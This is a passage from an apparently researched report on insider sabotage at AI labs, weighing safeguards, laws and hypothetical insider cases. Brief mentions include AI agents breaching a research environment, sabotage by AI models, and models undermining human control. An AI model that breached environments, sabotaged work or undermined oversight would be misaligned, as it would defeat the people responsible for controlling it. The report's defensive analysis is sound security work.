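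## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

The two rules that most limit the damage one insider can do are giving people only the access their jobs require and having a second person approve sensitive changes before they take effect. Neither helps much against an executive whose subordinates do the approving. Fair treatment and a safe way to report threats may prevent some acts. No published study has tested any of these measures against sabotage at an AI lab, and most of them take up researchers' time or reduce their trust.

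The evidence is also thin outside AI. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that many practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Sabotage is hard to study because it is rare. An employer that adopts a new rule and suffers no sabotage the following year would probably have suffered none anyway. The best studies therefore measure more common misconduct, such as theft by staff.

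### Limiting what one person can change

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires. It works well against people who don't need to use a system, including former employees. In the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues, fewer than half of the 49 saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Many used shared accounts, other people's accounts or hidden accounts they had set up earlier. Closing a departing employee's accounts and changing any shared passwords takes little work and is probably worthwhile, though the study can't be used to estimate how many attacks such precautions prevented elsewhere.

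Least privilege doesn't stop an engineer from damaging something she is supposed to work on. It also weakens over time because people keep their old permissions when they change teams. OpenAI now uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

Labs also restrict access to rooms. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers make eavesdropping harder, but an engineer with the right permissions can alter training code from any desk.

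Under two-person approval, a sensitive change takes effect only after a second authorised person agrees. The US National Security Agency adopted a version for system administrators after Edward Snowden copied its files in 2013. In May 2025, Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to model weights. Neither organisation has published figures on how many harmful acts the rule prevented.

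The rule should help most against a lone saboteur. In the earlier example, 1,000 employees each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to sabotage a model, which made it 63% likely that at least one would act. If sabotage requires two people, the chance that the lab employs at least two willing employees is 26%, and they would still have to find each other without giving themselves away.

But the second person must also understand what they are approving. Auditors in the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues fully identified a given piece of sabotage only 17% of the time. A reviewer who did equally well would usually miss a single hidden fault, but would have an 84% chance of catching at least one of ten if the chance of spotting each was independent. Approval therefore protects much better against repeated sabotage than against a single, well-hidden act.

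### Keeping records and repeating experiments

A provenance record helps investigators find out which account made a harmful change, but it doesn't block the change. It may deter an ambitious employee who wants to protect his career. It may not deter a coerced employee, who may fear the people threatening her more than dismissal, or someone who has stolen a colleague's login and expects the colleague to take the blame. Security staff who can edit the records could remove evidence of their own changes, so a lab needs to store a copy that they can't alter.

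OpenAI said it used its internal AI models to identify who planted the recorder in its conference room and trace the device's origins, according to Reuters' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. This is the company's own account, and a physical device is easier to trace than a small error in code. Banerjee and Aarne judge that tamper-proof logs, records of training data and methods for auditing models are still underdeveloped.

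Independent replication is better suited to catching a researcher who falsifies results. It is affordable for small experiments. Repeating the two-day test in the earlier example costs $9,600, compared with $28.8 million for the 60-day run. If a lab with 10,000 chips uses 30% of its computing for experiments and repeats one in ten, the repeats take 3% of its computing, or about $5.3 million a year.

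A lab that uses 3% of its compute for a year to replicate experiments gives up as much as it would lose to a saboteur who slowed every chip by 3% over the same period. That would be hard to justify if replication caught only sabotage, but it also catches honest mistakes, which are far more common. A lab could get more from the same amount of compute by replicating experiments whose results are about to change a large training run. It should also include some that made a promising method look bad, because nobody else is likely to test that method again. Replication can't detect a research director who prevents the right experiment from taking place.

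### Vetting and monitoring staff

Vetting is mainly meant to catch placed insiders. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it, and that it expected more of them. A lab can catch some of them by speaking to former supervisors and meeting candidates in person. Checking official records may not be enough, since KnowBe4 did so and found nothing wrong with a North Korean who was using a real American's identity.

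A government security clearance involves a much deeper investigation of a person's finances, foreign contacts and past, with further checks later. It still misses some spies, such as Aldrich Ames, who held a clearance and passed two lie-detector tests while working for Moscow. Known cases don't show how well clearances work overall, because nobody knows how many people the process rejected or discouraged from applying. Delaney and colleagues conclude that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. Vetting at hiring is also unlikely to identify an employee whom somebody recruits or threatens years later.

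Monitoring, which continues after hiring, is most useful against theft, because copying thousands of files looks different from ordinary work. Sabotage is harder to spot because changing one filtering rule looks like a data engineer's routine work. According to Help Net Security, AI systems at OpenAI now sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and people make the high-impact decisions. This reduces the work of examining alerts, but even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people if it searched the whole workforce for saboteurs.

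The best evidence for monitoring comes from a study of 392 American restaurants by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee. The restaurants installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22%, and revenue rose. Unlike sabotage at an AI lab, theft by waiters is frequent enough to count and follows recognisable patterns.

Monitoring can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under surveillance were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and work slowly on purpose. This could be because employers monitor people who already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half the participants that they were being monitored, and this group cheated more on a task. The monitored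 people seemed to feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among those who thought their employer treated them fairly.

Cheating on a short task is very different from sabotaging a training run, but labs still have good reason to avoid the most intrusive monitoring. Recording every change to a shared dataset gives investigators a lot of information about the research while revealing little about anyone's private life. Reading employees' personal messages would expose much more of their private lives, provide less information about the research, and be more likely to create a grievance.

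### Reporting channels and fair treatment

A confidential reporting channel is the main safeguard for coerced employees. It can also help colleagues who notice something wrong. In 31% of the cases in the 2005 study, someone else knew something about the saboteur's plans or actions. Delaney and colleagues want labs to tell regulators whether they offer such a channel to staff who think someone is targeting them, and whether they train employees to recognise coercion. Neither a placed insider nor a saboteur who confides in nobody will use the channel.

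A reporting channel achieves little if the people who receive the reports ignore them. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring of new models say the company added no safeguards. Independent researchers who found security flaws told the *New York Times* that OpenAI initially disregarded them too, as Frenkel and colleagues report. An employee who had seen those warnings fail might not bother to report a stranger's questions.

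Fair treatment addresses the grievances behind most known sabotage. In Jerald Greenberg's 1990 study, a manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while those at the other gave a brief and unsympathetic explanation. Theft rose at both plants, but much more at the second, and it did not rise at a third plant where pay was unchanged. Three factories are a small sample, but the finding suggests that explaining bad news respectfully can help even when the news itself is the same. AI labs could give such explanations when they cancel a project or reassign a team's chips.

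*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), from Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme, recommends that employers supplement restrictions and punishment with measures that help staff feel engaged in their work, close to their colleagues and supported by the organisation. Its exploratory survey linked stronger support with less misconduct. This correlation doesn't show that support reduces misconduct, because a well-run company might have both better support and better security.

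Treating employees kindly costs little, and most would welcome it even if there were no risk of sabotage. But it will not deter a spy who took the job to serve a foreign state, and it may not change the mind of someone who thinks the lab's work could kill millions.

### What the leading labs promise

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers a lab could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the standard operations of the most capable states, and level 5 covers their highest-priority operations. An employee acting alone belongs at level 3, but an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service is better understood as part of a level 4 or 5 attack.

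These levels concern theft of the weights, so a high level is incomplete evidence of protection against sabotage.

Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 but excluded "sophisticated insiders" from their scope. Its policy at the time included in this group anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request more access. That would cover many ordinary engineers as well as trained spies. The group was still excluded in February 2026, when a new policy recommended that the industry defend itself even against a chief executive. In November, the company told the *Financial Times* that it used strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has also recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to Constantin.

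Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside or outside the company. In December 2025 the company listed "insider-risk programs" among its defences, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company has since hired from the CIA. Outsiders can't judge from this how well the programmes work.

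The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also proposes extra precautions for important uses of models inside the company. These precautions address models that undermine human control, and would help against a human saboteur only where the same checks also apply to people.

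Hostile tests would be more informative than any of these promises. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs hire specialists to attack their systems as an insider would, including one helped by a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise similar exercises with teams from its intelligence agencies.

### What laws and agreements require

Several rules now mention insiders at AI companies, but they mainly require plans and reports.

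| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it says about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Requirements substantially identical to California's |
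| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act | Signatories must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by AI models, and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office |
| S. 5601, a US Senate bill | Introduced on September 29, 2026; not law | Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon would report on vetting, access controls and measures against insiders |
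| White House accord with six technology companies | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Internal and external auditors would assess safety, with no specific protection against insiders |

SB 53 sets no minimum standard, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so a company with a weak plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it. The provision on unauthorised changes covers only model weights, so a falsified evaluation could fall outside it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt. If an intern at a Californian lab did what ByteDance alleges, the company would probably not have to report it to the state.

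The Senate bill addresses the problem more directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that used a model from a company that had. These companies would have to report known or suspected espionage, sabotage and manipulation affecting their models, recertify their information every 90 days, and report any acute risk to national security within 72 hours. This would make it harder for companies to conceal sabotage they discover, though saboteurs could still go undetected.

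US rules may change soon, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Democrat is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. However, President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers "self-policing", according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

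### Speed and openness against security

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Reuters reported, in an article republished by NDTV, that he shared the memo with some board members after an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messages that year. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He later said the company had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

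Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition explains the weak security. He wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's most powerful adversaries. OpenAI disagrees. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". Finding the recorder partly supports her claim, but it can't show how many other threats the company has missed.

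There are serious arguments for keeping a lab open. Machine learning grew out of universities, where scientists discussed their work freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of that culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. A researcher who can read about another team's failed experiments won't waste a month repeating them. She may also spot an error the other team missed, so openness helps protect against falsified results. A careful company that slows itself down with restrictions might also lose its lead to a less careful one.

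The case for tighter security rests on the same rivalry, since a lab gains little from being six months ahead if a competitor can read its methods. In late October 2026, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data involved as business contacts and basic account records. If Cathedral's account is right, broad internal access to those discussions helped the intruder as well as the staff.

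A lab can keep much of its open discussion and still make sabotage harder. It could let most researchers read about failed experiments while strictly limiting who can edit shared data and training code. Limits on editing would do little to prevent theft, which requires only read access.

Even limited controls take up researchers' time. If approvals and access requests take ten minutes of each working day for 1,000 researchers, the lab loses about 2% of their time, equivalent to 21 full-time researchers. At $1 million a year per researcher, the controls cost $21 million a year. To recover that in computing alone, they would have to prevent the complete loss of the $28.8 million run in the earlier example about three times every four years, which is more often than any lab is likely to suffer sabotage.

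The calculation leaves out stolen secrets, lost contracts and harm to the public. The company would bear only some of these losses, so it may rationally spend less on security than everyone else would like. Gekker and colleagues interviewed and convened more than 20 leaders and experts, who prioritized public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for security firms that could gain from such spending. The economic argument is still sound, but taxpayers might reasonably ask the companies to pay, since some are among the most valuable in the world.

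### Dependence on foreign researchers

American labs would lose a large part of their research staff if they employed only citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. These figures suggest how much the industry depends on people from abroad, though they don't show the researchers' present citizenship.

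On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models.

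Supporters of nationality restrictions can point out that a foreign government may have power over an employee's passport, property or parents, and that no lab can remove that pressure. Even a small chance that a foreign government will recruit an employee might seem too high if that employee can alter a model the military will use. It is also easier to apply a rule about nationality than to judge whether someone is loyal.

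Opponents reply that such a rule would exclude thousands of honest people and still miss American-born insiders. Excluded researchers might take their skills to a rival country, giving it some of the knowledge the rule was meant to protect. The China Initiative showed that focusing on one country can damage trust without catching many spies.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a clear framework for judging the risk of each sensitive job and person. A week before the Commerce Department's letter, a presidential memorandum had told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies that they could help willing labs with vetting. Case-by-case vetting looks better than a general ban because reviewers can consider undisclosed payments and other specific warning signs. But it also gives the government influence over whom private companies employ, so rejected employees would need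 a way to learn the reasons and challenge mistakes.

### Could security silence whistleblowers?

Access rules intended to stop saboteurs can also discourage employees from exposing dangerous work. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over its rules on sensitive information. They wrote in an open letter that the public manner of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their contacts with outside organisations, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

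OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A company needs to enforce its access rules, since an employee can always claim a good motive. But OpenAI has not published the evidence, so other employees can't tell exactly what the three researchers did wrong and may avoid legitimate contact with outside evaluators to be safe.

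California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report that they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that it has broken the act. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate, but the act does not name outside safety groups as recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. These protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who discovered the same danger might have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law.

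The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Neither law protects an employee who damages a training run or falsifies a test to make a point. But both give worried employees a protected way to report some concerns instead, so a lab that wants to prevent sabotage has a selfish reason to support them.

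### A coerced engineer

In a hypothetical case, an engineer maintains the code that prepares training data at an American lab. She has worked there for four years, likes her colleagues and has no debts. An official in her home country tells her that her father will go to prison unless she makes one small change that lets corrupted data through the filters.

Vetting found no threat against the employee because nobody was threatening her when she was hired. A new check might show that her parents live abroad, but that is also true of hundreds of her colleagues. Least privilege keeps her away from the weights and the evaluations, but she needs access to the filters to do her job. A colleague must approve the change, and he may well miss a subtle fault in code that she understands better than he does. Monitoring software would show only a normal edit made during her normal hours.

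The provenance record will identify her account if anyone finds the fault. This may not deter her, since she fears for her father more than for her career. By the time the fault is found, the lab may also have trained on the data for weeks. Repeating the whole run would be too expensive, but a second team could rebuild a sample of the filtered data from the original sources and compare it with hers at a small fraction of the cost. That is probably the best technical check in this case, but the sample might leave out the few documents that matter.

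An employee with no grievance might be pressured to alter an experiment by threats against her father. Fair treatment won't remove that pressure, but it might persuade her to trust the company's reporting channel, which offers the best chance of stopping the change before she makes it. The channel will fail if she expects to lose her job and visa for using it, so the lab needs to promise beforehand that an employee who reports a threat will keep her post and pay while others take over her sensitive work. The lab can find her a lawyer and contact the FBI, but it can't protect her father, so she may decide that silence is safer for him.

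### An executive

A lab's head of research might secretly agree to help a foreign competitor in return for a large stake in it. He could then cancel a promising project, give its chips to a weaker one and tell the evaluators to drop a test that might delay a release.

Background checks before his appointment would have found nothing, since the competitor approached him later. He doesn't need edit access to any code, so least privilege hardly affects him. Two-person approval fails if the second person reports to him, and works better if the approver answers to the board. The provenance record shows that other people changed the plans and cancelled the test. It would show his part only if the lab required him to give such orders in writing, with reasons.

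Replication can expose a false result, but not an experiment that a senior insider prevented. Monitoring might detect a secret payment or message if security staff are allowed to investigate someone so senior and he can't stop them. He is already well paid and widely admired, so the lab can't influence him through fair treatment. The evaluators could report him, but a complaint through the ordinary chain of command would reach him or his friends. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring companies to regularly tell their officers and directors about reports made through the anonymous channel, except for an officer whom the report accuses.

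The board is supposed to be the final check, but it can also come under pressure. In November 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang admitted an affair with a woman whom US intelligence officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The board opened an independent investigation, and Huang resigned on November 12. The directors said on November 17 that they did not intend to bring him back, but he returned to the job on November 23 after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to reinstate him, as Lau and colleagues report. The officials' belief is not proof, and these accounts do not establish that Huang gave the woman any secrets or harmed Nvidia's research.
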